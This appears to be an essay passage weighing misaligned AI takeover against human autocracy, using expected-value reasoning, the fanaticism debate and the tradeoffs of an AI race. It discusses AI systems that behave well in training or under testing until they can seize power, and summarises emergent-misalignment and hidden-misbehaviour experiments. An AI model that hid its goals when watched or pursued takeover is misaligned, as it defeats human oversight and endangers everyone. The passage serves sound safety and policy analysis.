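Several readers thought the argument depended on alignment being easy. One thought Davidson would be right if companies kept training AI mostly to predict text, with a little feedback from people. But this reader expected companies to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for getting results. When Davidson asked whether this affected how bad a takeover would be, which was his subject, or only how likely it was, the reader said both.

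A misaligned AI takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is hard. Misaligned AI takes over 2% of the time if alignment is easy and 40% of the time if it is hard. The easy case then adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a takeover, and the hard case adds 8. If a takeover happens, Bayes' rule gives an 83% chance that alignment was hard, up from 20%. So even someone who thinks alignment is probably easy should expect most takeovers to come from AI systems with goals their developers had little control over.

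Another reader doubted that good behaviour in training reveals much about an AI's goals. An AI clever enough to take over would behave perfectly until it had the chance, whatever it wanted, because behaving badly would lead its developers to change it. Training rewards the behaviour whatever goal produces it. This objection is strongest for very capable systems that already have long-term plans. It is weaker early in training, when a model can't yet reason about what its developers will do and may just acquire the habits they reward.

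A similar argument was about whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is nice or only plays a nice character. One participant said that if someone plays a role in every relevant situation, it is no longer only a role. Another replied that having just taken over the world would be very different from any situation in training, so past good behaviour might not continue. Nobody can safely test this with an AI that really could take over, and an AI that suspected it was being tested might behave well for that reason.

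Readers also disagreed about whether AI goals would be recognisable. Reinforcement learning often produces goals the trainers never intended, and one reader cited a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. The reader later conceded that an unintended goal isn't necessarily alien, since people can easily understand "find the rulers", but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe.

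The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause extinction than a human takeover, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Someone replied that no person has ever had enough power to test this. They added that Hitler needed other people to keep him in power, and that if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic thought even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors' world could still improve.

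Several people have argued that a human takeover leaves more chance of recovery, because a human ruler can die or change his mind and probably values other people in some way. One reply is that he would ask his AI to lock in his rule, which would remove most of this advantage.

Another objection is that a dictator may have terrible plans for the people around him, but few people have strong wishes about distant galaxies. One reader therefore expected a human takeover to leave most of the universe fairly good and only the dictator's surroundings awful. Another thought that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send probes to collect all the energy he could, leaving nothing for anyone else. That second outcome would be bad for the galaxies' potential inhabitants, but it is much closer to an empty future than to one full of suffering.

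### What misaligned models seem to want

There is some experimental evidence about models that behave badly, but none about a model that has taken over. Most of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a language model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by giving models further training on code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seems to have learned something about intentions as well as code.

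The 2026 paper compares two explanations. Flawed code with no innocent reason for it may be evidence that its author is malicious, so the model learns to imitate a malicious author everywhere. Or the wider change may be an accident of training, because some of the internal adjustments that help with bad code also affect other behaviour. The paper reports that in a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same small set of internal patterns. Those patterns were present before the fine-tuning, and on either explanation the bad character was partly there already.

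*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether AI could learn cruelty from human writing. It compares the internal features of four openly available models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around a model's rules. It weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Turning up single features could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. Fine-tuning on documents written by people did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Training on text about villains therefore seems to matter less than training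 on a villain's answers. That is mildly reassuring, because developers have more control over the answers they train an AI to give than over everything people have ever written.

A misaligned model's description of itself is also poor evidence of how it will behave. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned AI systems. Ordinary tests can also miss bad behaviour. In experiments described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their bad training data. Further training on harmless data removed the signs of misalignment from general tests, but the models still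 misbehaved on those prompts.

These results support Davidson on one point, since the misaligned models behaved like recognisable human types rather than aliens. But the types were unpleasant, and a malicious human type is closer than an alien one to the sadism and revenge he thought AI would lack.

These experiments are weak evidence about a takeover. Researchers deliberately trained the models on bad data, then mostly measured their answers to questions. A 20% rate of nasty answers does not imply a 20% chance of nasty goals, and a cruel answer in one conversation does not show a lasting plan to be cruel. A system that could take over the world would have had far more training on long tasks, and it might have become dangerous without any villainous persona. The experiments make it a little more plausible than it was in 2024 that an AI could learn cruelty from people, but they do not establish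 how likely this is.

### Counting both sides

In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a regime worth −1,000 gave autocracy an expected value of −21.5, which is worse than an empty future, worth 0. But if an AI takeover has a 2% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 and otherwise leaves an empty future, its expected value is −20. The difference between autocracy and AI takeover then falls from 21.5 points to 1.5. If the chance of the −1,000 outcome under AI takeover were 2.15%, the two expected values would be equal.

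A fuller calculation would also include takeovers with better outcomes. In the next table, the 25% chance of extinction comes from Redwood Research, and the other figures are invented.

| Outcome of an AI takeover | Chance | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and an empty future | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| People survive with little power | 48% | +1 | +0.5 |
| Partly good by human standards | 25% | +40 | +10 |
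| Extreme suffering | 2% | −1,000 | −20 |
| All outcomes | 100% | | −9.5 |

Extinction and survival without power, the outcomes most people argue about, make up almost three quarters of the probability but contribute almost nothing to the total.

Let p be the chance of extreme suffering under autocracy and q the chance after an AI takeover. If extreme suffering is equally bad on both sides, at −X, and the other AI outcomes are worth b on average, then autocracy's advantage over an AI takeover is

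30(1 − p) − b(1 − q) − (p − q)X

When p equals q, the last term is zero, so the side with the better ordinary outcomes is preferable no matter how bad extreme suffering is. When p and q differ and X is very large, ordinary outcomes hardly matter and the side with the smaller chance of extreme suffering is preferable. At an X of 1,000, each percentage point of difference between p and q changes the comparison by 10 points. We therefore can't settle the comparison by estimating p alone, however carefully.

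However, the worst cases might not be equally bad. A dictator who wants his enemies to suffer might try to cause the most intense pain possible, while an AI pursuing some distorted version of its training might cause suffering without trying to maximise it. Redwood Research thinks the results of such goals would probably be much less bad than deliberately maximised suffering. If the worst AI outcome were worth −300 instead of −1,000, a 2% chance of it would lower the expected value by only 6 points.

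The two unknowns on the AI side, b and q, probably rise and fall together. An AI with thoroughly alien goals would probably leave a future with little that people value, but it would have no reason to want anyone to suffer. An AI with recognisably human goals might build something good, but it might also have learned to punish. Suppose alien goals mean a b of 0 and a q of 0.1%, while human-like goals mean a b of +20 and a q of 4%. The expected value is then −1 for alien goals and −20.8 for human-like goals, even though the typical outcome is much better with human-like goals. Davidson's confidence that AI goals will be recognisable is therefore a reason for optimism about most takeovers, but it weakens his other argument, that an AI would be much less likely than a person to be cruel.

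## Whether a small chance of enormous harm should decide

Most of the terrible cases described so far are improbable, under both human rulers and AI systems. To see how much an improbable case should count, suppose for now that a misaligned takeover always leaves an empty future worth 0, and that autocracy leads either to an ordinary regime worth +30 or to the worst kind, worth −5,000. A regime that spent everything on causing suffering would be worth −5,000 if it took 50 units of the greatest happiness to make up for one unit of the worst suffering.

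If the worst kind has a weight of 1%, the expected value of autocracy is 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 5,000, or −20.3. If it has a weight of 0.01%, the expected value is +29.5. The break-even weight is about 0.6%.

### The argument that the worst regimes dominate

The argument has four premises.

1. A regime with obedient AI could create a future more than a hundred times as bad as an ordinary autocratic future is good.
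2. The chance of such a regime is not small enough to make up for how bad it would be.
3. The right way to value an uncertain future is by its expected value.
4. A misaligned takeover doesn't carry a similar chance of something equally bad.

Someone who accepts all four should prefer a misaligned takeover to autocracy, which is strange. In the 1% case, a government that followed the argument would give up a 99% chance of a tolerable world under autocracy for the certainty of an empty one.

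Some critics of the argument say there is a limit to how bad a future can be. Others say people should ignore very small chances, and others accept both the values and the chances but want to combine them differently. The table applies some of these rules to the two cases. A positive number means autocracy is better than the misaligned takeover.

| How to value autocracy | 1% chance of −5,000 | 0.01% chance of −5,000 |
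|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −20.3 | +29.5 |
| Expected value, if nothing counts as worse than −100 | +28.7 | +30.0 |
| Expected value, ignoring outcomes with a chance below 0.1% | −20.3 | +30 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, for a fairly cautious person | −70.1 | +29.0 |
| Maximin (judge each option by its worst possible outcome) | −5,000 | −5,000 |

Maximin is the only rule that favours the AI takeover in the 0.01% case, and the limit on harm is the only one that favours autocracy in the 1% case, so neither case depends much on what people think about tiny probabilities. Under plain expected value, a regime with a 0.01% chance would have to be worse than about −300,000 to outweigh everything else. If it were worth −5 million, the expected value of autocracy would be about −470, but anyone who ignored chances that small would still value autocracy at +30.

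### Fanaticism about expected value

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any modest one that is certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the version for harm, which is that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research into a strange way of running minds on computers. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's own intuition is that choosing the research is wrong, but he argues that every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse.

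*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one that has a slightly lower chance of giving a hundred years, and so on. Each swap looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of life, and dies that night.

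Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It can be timid, meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. It can be reckless and imply that all 50,000 swaps are worth making. Or it can allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

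The same argument applies to harm. A 99.9% chance that a regime ten times as bad wins seems clearly worse than the certainty that a mildly bad one does. If this step is repeated often enough, a tiny chance that an unimaginably cruel regime wins comes out worse than the certainty of the mildly bad one. Avoiding that conclusion requires timidity, the view that at some step, making the regime vastly worse doesn't make up for a slightly lower chance that it wins. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially hard to defend for harm, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

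Wilkinson's strongest argument is about ignorance of the distant past. Suppose someone turns down a tiny chance of an enormous good in favour of a modest certain one. The total value of the world includes the lives of people in the ancient Indus Valley, and nobody knows how good those lives were. If this uncertainty is suitably heavy-tailed, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost everyone agrees that such an option is better, so the person should switch to the long shot. But if archaeologists discovered how good life in the Indus Valley had been, the person would switch back, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

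The argument requires a particular kind of uncertainty, and Wilkinson concedes that we may know enough about some past events to rule out that uncertainty. Tarsney (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case.

Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who accepts a few weak principles must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. The equivalent for harm is that any chance of endless suffering outweighs any finite harm. A ruler with obedient AI might want to punish his enemies forever, so a reckless person who gave endless punishment even a one-in-a-trillion chance could ignore ordinary autocracies.

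### A limit on how bad a future can be

Expected value reasoning avoids recklessness only if value has a limit. With a limit of −100, autocracy still has the higher expected value in the 1% case, as it would with any limit above the break-even value of −2,970 calculated earlier.

There are two reasons to accept a limit. One is that a regime has finite resources and can cause only so much suffering. This is an empirical claim, and the debate over fanaticism gives no reason to reject it. The other is that beyond some point, additional suffering hardly makes the world any worse. Anyone who accepts a limit for this second reason must say that torturing eight trillion people may be barely worse than torturing eight billion.

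Such a limit also makes the ranking depend on the size of the values, even when their proportions stay the same. If every value in the 1% case were a hundred times smaller, an ordinary autocracy would be worth +0.3 and the worst would be worth −50. The worst regime would then be within the limit of −100, and autocracy would have an expected value of −0.2, which is worse than an empty future. With the original values, the limit makes autocracy better than an empty future. Wilkinson thinks a ranking should not change in this way.

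A limit on how bad the universe can be also makes the importance of our choices depend on places we can't affect, which Beckstead and Thomas find strange. If a terrible civilisation in another galaxy had already brought the universe close to that limit, a new tyrant on Earth could make it only slightly worse.

Someone could be unsure whether harm has a limit. In the 1% case, if they give a 90% chance to a limit of −100 and a 10% chance to the regime being worth −5,000, they would value autocracy at about +24. But if the alternative view allows unlimited harm, a small chance of enormous harm can still decide the matter, even though they think a limit is likely. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles uncertainty about ethics with expected utility, and gives any credence to a reckless theory, has to be reckless too.

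### Ignoring very small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he warned, they may needlessly end up poor and close to death by repeatedly paying for long shots. He also pointed out that people live only once. Nobody can take enough long shots in one lifetime for the gains and losses to average out to the expected value.

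Wilkinson replied that moral decisions are different because how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and their long shots can average out even if one person's don't. This reply seems fairly good for charitable donations but weaker for the permanent control of humanity's future. Lock-in would happen at most once, and our future would contain no other worlds to make up for a bad result.

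The rule still wouldn't make autocracy the better option in the 1% case unless the cut-off was above 1%. Some people seem to have a cut-off that high. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, or judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than a safe one. He thinks anyone who reflected on this would see it was foolish, and he seems to be right.

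A cut-off also causes problems when people describe the possibilities in more detail. Suppose the 1% is divided among a hundred would-be tyrants, each with a 0.01% chance. Someone who ignored every chance below 0.1% would ignore all of them, even though the total danger hadn't changed.

To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas describe a method they call tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small slice of probability at each end, and averages the rest, using the slices only to break ties. With slices of 0.1%, 0.9 percentage points of the hundred tyrants' combined probability remain, and autocracy is worth about −15. They don't endorse the method, because close to the cut-off, a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value.

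Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other problems with ignoring improbable states. Someone who ignores a 0.01% chance has no reason to reduce it to 0.001%, or to care whether the regime is worth −5,000 or −5 million. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either brings back fanatical verdicts or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cut-off change with the context doesn't help.

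### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person can care about risk in a way that expected value leaves out. In Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, she describes three separate components of a decision, which are how good the outcomes are, how likely they are, and the person's attitude to risk. With two outcomes, her rule starts from the worse one and adds the improvement from getting the better one, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting it. For a chance p of a regime worth −X, the value of autocracy is

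−X + r(1 − p) × (30 + X)

According to *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), r can be any continuous function that always increases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². In the 1% case, they would multiply the improvement by 0.99², or 0.9801, so the worst regime would count almost as if it had a 2% chance. Autocracy would then be worth −70.1, and the break-even chance would fall from about 0.6% to about 0.3%.

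A risk-seeking person might use r(p) = √p instead, which gives +4.8 in the 1% case. Two officials could therefore agree on every value and probability, yet one would prefer the autocracy and the other the AI takeover. Buchak's theory allows both attitudes to risk, which is easier to accept when someone is choosing a pension than when they are taking a risk on behalf of everyone alive.

A cautious person would reach a negative verdict in the 0.01% case only if r were extreme. With r(p) = p¹⁰⁰, autocracy would be worth about −20, but someone that cautious would treat a 99% chance of success as if it were 37%. The theory also doesn't avoid fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if there is no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, a large enough outcome can still make up for a small weight.

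### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself can make extreme outcomes more important. If people estimating a danger from limited data knew how widely outcomes varied, the chance of an extreme might fall as quickly as it does in a bell curve. Because they don't know, they have to average over all the amounts of variation that the data allow, and the averaged curve has a heavier tail, even with more data.

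If damage grows quickly enough as outcomes get worse, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem and concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could fail for climate change.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only when the tail is fat and people are strongly averse to risk. Weitzman gives similar conditions in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, including a coefficient of relative risk aversion above one. Above that level, the standard formula for welfare lets losses grow without limit as income approaches zero. The theorem therefore depends on assuming that harm has no limit, which people could reject for AI too. Weitzman later described the infinite version as empirically unbelievable, though he still thought fat tails could matter a great deal.

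The answer depends mostly on assumptions about extremes nobody has seen. The next example starts with a regime worth −5,000 that has a 0.01% chance, then adds regimes ten times as bad, a hundred times as bad and so on. Each worse regime is less likely than the one before, and the table shows the result for three invented rates at which the probability falls.

| Each tenfold increase in badness divides the chance by | Contributions to the expected value | Expected value of autocracy |
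|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5, −0.25, −0.125, … | About +29 |
| 10 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, … | No lower limit, and negative once the list has 60 regimes |
| 5 | −0.5, −1, −2, … | No lower limit, and negative once the list has 6 regimes |

No historical record could tell us which row is right, because none of these regimes has ever existed. A physical limit on harm would help in some cases. If nothing could be worse than −500 million, only six regimes would be left, and the middle row would give about +27, but the bottom row would still give about −1.5. Someone who chose 5 instead of 20 as a rough guess would decide the comparison without noticing.

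If the best futures have a heavy tail too, the good outcomes may add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, which leaves the expected value undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that this may be true of humanity's future, at least for people who add up the value of all lives and care equally about lives at any time. Expected value theory alone could then never rank any option above another, so it could not compare autocracy with an AI takeover. Some risk-sensitive rules would avoid this, but Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory to handle such cases.

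### Small chances and unknown chances

We may know that a chance is small, or it may only look small because we know very little. If someone draws one ticket at random from a box of 10,000, each has a 0.01% chance of being picked. An expert who thinks about the future of dictatorship for an afternoon might also write down 0.01%, but on much weaker evidence.

The expert should also allow for being wrong. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the analysis is sound and the worst regime has a 0.01% chance, and a 2% chance that the expert has misunderstood the problem so badly that the real chance is 50%. The overall probability is then 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1%, which lowers the expected value of autocracy from +29.5 to about −21. To defend the 0.01% estimate, the expert would have to be extremely confident in the reasoning behind it, which is hard for an event that has never happened.

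Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that when the evidence isn't precise enough to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, rounding it down to zero is sometimes reasonable. Weitzman (2009) drew nearly the opposite lesson about climate change in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, arguing that the chance of a disastrous collapse in welfare is not negligible, even though nobody can know it objectively.

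The sensible response depends on why the probability is unknown. Someone might invent a story about a ruler who destroys the galaxy because a stranger predicted it. Nothing favours this story over the opposite one, in which the same ruler saves the galaxy, so ignoring both seems fine. The worst regimes are different because several past rulers have tortured people on a large scale, and we don't know how likely such a ruler is to control obedient AI. That is a reason to be unsure whether the probability is perhaps 0.1% or 10%, but a poor reason to treat it as zero.

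Known and unknown chances also call for different actions, because more research could change an estimate of how dangerous a particular regime would be but not the odds of a fair draw.

### What counts as the worst plausible regime

Some people refuse to put any number on such chances and follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With misaligned AI valued at 0, maximin favours the AI takeover whether the worst regime has a 1% chance or one in a trillion. Nobody lives by this rule, because they could never cross a road for a better lunch when a car might kill them. If their house could also burn down and kill them while they stayed at home, maximin would rank the two options equally.

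The comparison between autocracy and AI has the same problem, because a misaligned takeover could also lead to extreme suffering. If the worst outcome on each side is worth −5,000, maximin ranks them equally. If the worst AI outcome is worth −4,999, maximin favours the AI takeover, even if that outcome is almost certain and the worst regime has a one-in-a-million chance. A tie gives no guidance, and a verdict that depends on a slight difference between two imagined outcomes is not much more useful.

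People often try to keep small chances of enormous harm from deciding the comparison by considering only plausible outcomes. But they may call an outcome plausible because its chance is above some cut-off, because someone can explain step by step how it would happen, or just because nothing we know rules it out. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of arising can easily pass the last test.

Even if everyone agrees to use a cut-off, somebody has to choose it. Suppose autocracy has a 5% chance of a regime worth −100 and a 0.5% chance of one worth −5,000, while an AI takeover has a 2% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 0.

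| Smallest chance that counts as plausible | Worst plausible autocracy | Worst plausible AI takeover | Better option under maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −100 | 0 | AI takeover |
| 1% | −100 | −1,000 | Autocracy |
| 0.1% | −5,000 | −1,000 | AI takeover |

The verdict changes twice, although the outcomes and their chances are the same in every row. Autocracy has the better expected value, at about −1.7 compared with −20 for the AI takeover. An official who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing a cut-off and calling everything below it far-fetched. Using a different cut-off for each side would make this easier. For example, the official might treat a rival government's worst leader as plausible at 0.1% but dismiss an AI that tortures people as science fiction at 2%.

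Gamma-maximin is a less extreme version of maximin for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single figure. It compares the lowest expected value each option could have within its range. If the chance of a regime worth −5,000 is between 0.01% and 1%, the lowest expected value of autocracy is −20.3, so an AI takeover worth 0 is better. If the upper end is 0.5%, the lowest value is about +5, and autocracy is better. If an AI takeover also has a chance of up to 1% of an outcome worth −5,000, its own lowest value is −50, so autocracy would be better even with the wider range.

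The rule can therefore be used to choose between two sides that both have terrible extremes, but only because it uses the highest probability in each range. People have the least evidence for those probabilities and can exaggerate them most easily.

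## How much misalignment risk it is worth taking to stop an autocracy

Officials and companies decide how fast to build AI, how much testing to require and how hard to hold back a rival. They rarely face a direct choice between an autocracy and an AI takeover. Because hurrying may make an autocracy less likely to prevail and a misaligned takeover more likely, they need to know how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

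### The exchange rate

Suppose the future can go one of three ways. An autocracy gains lasting control with probability s, and its future is worth A. A misaligned takeover happens with probability t and is worth M. Otherwise neither happens, and the future is worth +100. The expected value is then

100 − s(100 − A) − t(100 − M)

Lowering s by one percentage point adds (100 − A)/100 to the expected value, and raising t by one point subtracts (100 − M)/100. The two changes cancel out if, for each point that s falls, t rises by

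R = (100 − A)/(100 − M)

R is the most misalignment risk worth accepting to make autocracy one percentage point less likely. The table sets M at 0 and values the worst regime at −1,000. The mixture is 95% typical regimes and 5% worst ones. The last column shows how far hurrying would have to lower the chance of autocracy to justify two extra percentage points of misalignment risk.

| Regime | Value (A) | Exchange rate (R) | Fall needed to justify two points |
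|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +50 | 0.5 | 4 points |
| Typical | +30 | 0.7 | 2.9 points |
| Mixture | −21.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 points |
| Worst | −1,000 | 11 | 0.2 points |

The mixture's rate of 1.2 is too high for 95% of the regimes in the mixture and about nine times too low for the rest. An official who used it for every rival would accept 1.2 points of misalignment risk against a typical regime, where the benefit is worth only 0.7. He would also refuse to accept two points against one of the worst regimes, where the benefit is worth 11.

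These rates depend on the assumptions. If nothing can be worse than −100, the rate for the worst regime falls to 2 and the rate for the mixture to about 0.8. If a future with neither autocracy nor takeover would be worth only +60, both 100s in the formula become 60, which lowers the rate for a typical regime to 0.5 and raises the rate for the worst to about 18. Allowing for extremely bad outcomes from misaligned AI lowers every rate, but only slightly if M is about −10.

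The mixture's rate is right only for a policy that makes every kind of regime less likely in the same proportion. In general, a policy's benefit is the change in each kind of regime's probability multiplied by that kind's rate, summed over all kinds. If hurrying removes five points of autocracy risk, all from typical regimes, it justifies 3.5 points of misalignment risk. If the five points are spread proportionally across the mixture, it justifies about 6.

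### Which regimes advocates of a race have in mind

People who want democracies to stay ahead usually don't say how bad a rival's rule would be. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI wins." Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an influential 2024 essay, argued that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would completely dominate countries without it. Neither argument depends on the character of the rival regime. The investor Marc Andreessen did name a country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI, in an essay against safety regulation.

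In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because it considers the party the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It points to Xinjiang, where the security services use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities. But it doesn't distinguish a one-party state like today's China from a totalitarian regime, and it extends its concern to any powerful authoritarian system with advanced AI.

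Choosing the most capable rival makes sense when deciding whose chip supply to restrict, but R also depends on A, and capability is weak evidence about A. Xinjiang is more relevant evidence, because it shows that a government can treat most of its citizens tolerably while treating one group terribly. Someone who expected that pattern to continue might put A somewhat below +30. To justify a rate near 11, they would have to expect the regime to become far worse than it is now.

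Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, he also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

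This limit implies that once the lead is gone, no reduction in misalignment risk is worth falling behind. Suppose one more year of delay would make a misaligned takeover 5 points less likely and Chinese dominance 4 points more likely. At the typical rate, the 4 points are worth 2.8 points of misalignment risk, so the delay is worthwhile. At the mixture's rate, they are worth 4.9, and the delay is barely worthwhile. At the worst regime's rate, they are worth 44, and the delay is not worthwhile. Amodei's limit would be right in this example only if he thought the Chinese government much worse than a typical autocracy, or if falling behind would itself raise the risk of a misaligned takeover.

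The second reason is Amodei's prediction, quoted by Bauschard, that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic's paper has some evidence for this. Only three of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. However, that test measures whether a model helps malicious users, which is weak evidence about whether it would seize power itself.

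A LessWrong post from June 2026, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, suggests that the Chinese government might be more careful. A party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong reason to stop an AI that could take it away. The post notes that China has turned down Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, even though both measures probably slow its AI companies. It also warns of a Chernobyl-like failure, in which officials hide a problem because nobody wants to be a troublemaker.

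If the party's preoccupation with control did make it careful, the party would be less likely to lose power to its own AI, but for the same reason more likely to keep power permanently.

### What a race might fail to buy

A country that takes extra risks to get ahead gains little unless its lead lasts. *Contain and verify*, by a former OpenAI researcher, points out that even if the United States safely built powerful AI before China, it would be unclear what should happen next. *Winning arms races* adds that a winner might be a year or two ahead, but its rivals would then know that such AI was possible and have strong reasons to copy or steal it. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no finish line. The leader might therefore have to accept more misalignment risk every year, even if its chance of stopping an autocracy rose only once or not at all.

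Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It thinks Chinese laboratories have kept up by exploiting loopholes in the restrictions and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The gap might have shrunk faster without the restrictions, so its shrinking doesn't show that they failed. But under Amodei's limit, the current lead would allow a pause of only a few months, well short of the year or two he wants.

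Unlike hurrying, restricting a rival's chips can widen the lead without giving anyone less time for safety. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic thinks that closing loopholes in the restrictions could secure a lead of 12–24 months, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing. If that is right, the restrictions reduce both the risk of autocratic control and the risk of misalignment, so the case for them doesn't depend on how much misalignment risk is worth taking to stop an autocracy.

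According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, ordinary safety rules affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt the United States. If so, dropping them to race faster would add misalignment risk while hardly reducing the chance of autocracy.

The race for the atomic bomb is the best historical argument for hurrying. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it mattered who built the bomb first, because the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. It adds that coming second, or even fourth, seems to have mattered less in the Cold War. The Allies were racing one of the worst regimes in history, so a rate like 11 was reasonable.

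Applying that example to China today means using the rate for the Nazis on a different kind of government. Outpacing China also wouldn't stop the United States from falling under fanatical rule itself.

### How a race could make the regimes worse

A race could change a rival's behaviour as well as its chances of winning. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Even a call to slow down can look hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of global AI governance.

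Fear could also strengthen the harshest people inside a regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race lowers the chance of lasting autocracy from 20% to 16% but raises the worst kind's share of autocratic victories from 5% to 8%. The average loss per autocratic victory then rises from 121.5 to 152.4 points, so the expected loss from autocracy goes from 0.20 × 121.5, or 24.3 points, to 0.16 × 152.4, or 24.4. A small rise in the worst regimes' share can therefore cancel a fairly large fall in the chance of autocracy, even before counting the extra misalignment risk. Nobody has measured how pressure from abroad would affect that share.

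The winning country could become an autocracy too. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* found it strange to assume that an American victory would put democracy in charge of AI, rather than whoever held power at the time. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* complains that people treat the superiority of American-controlled AI as an axiom. Some industry leaders share part of the worry. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named losing control of AI and concentrating too much power in one person or company as its two main risks. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

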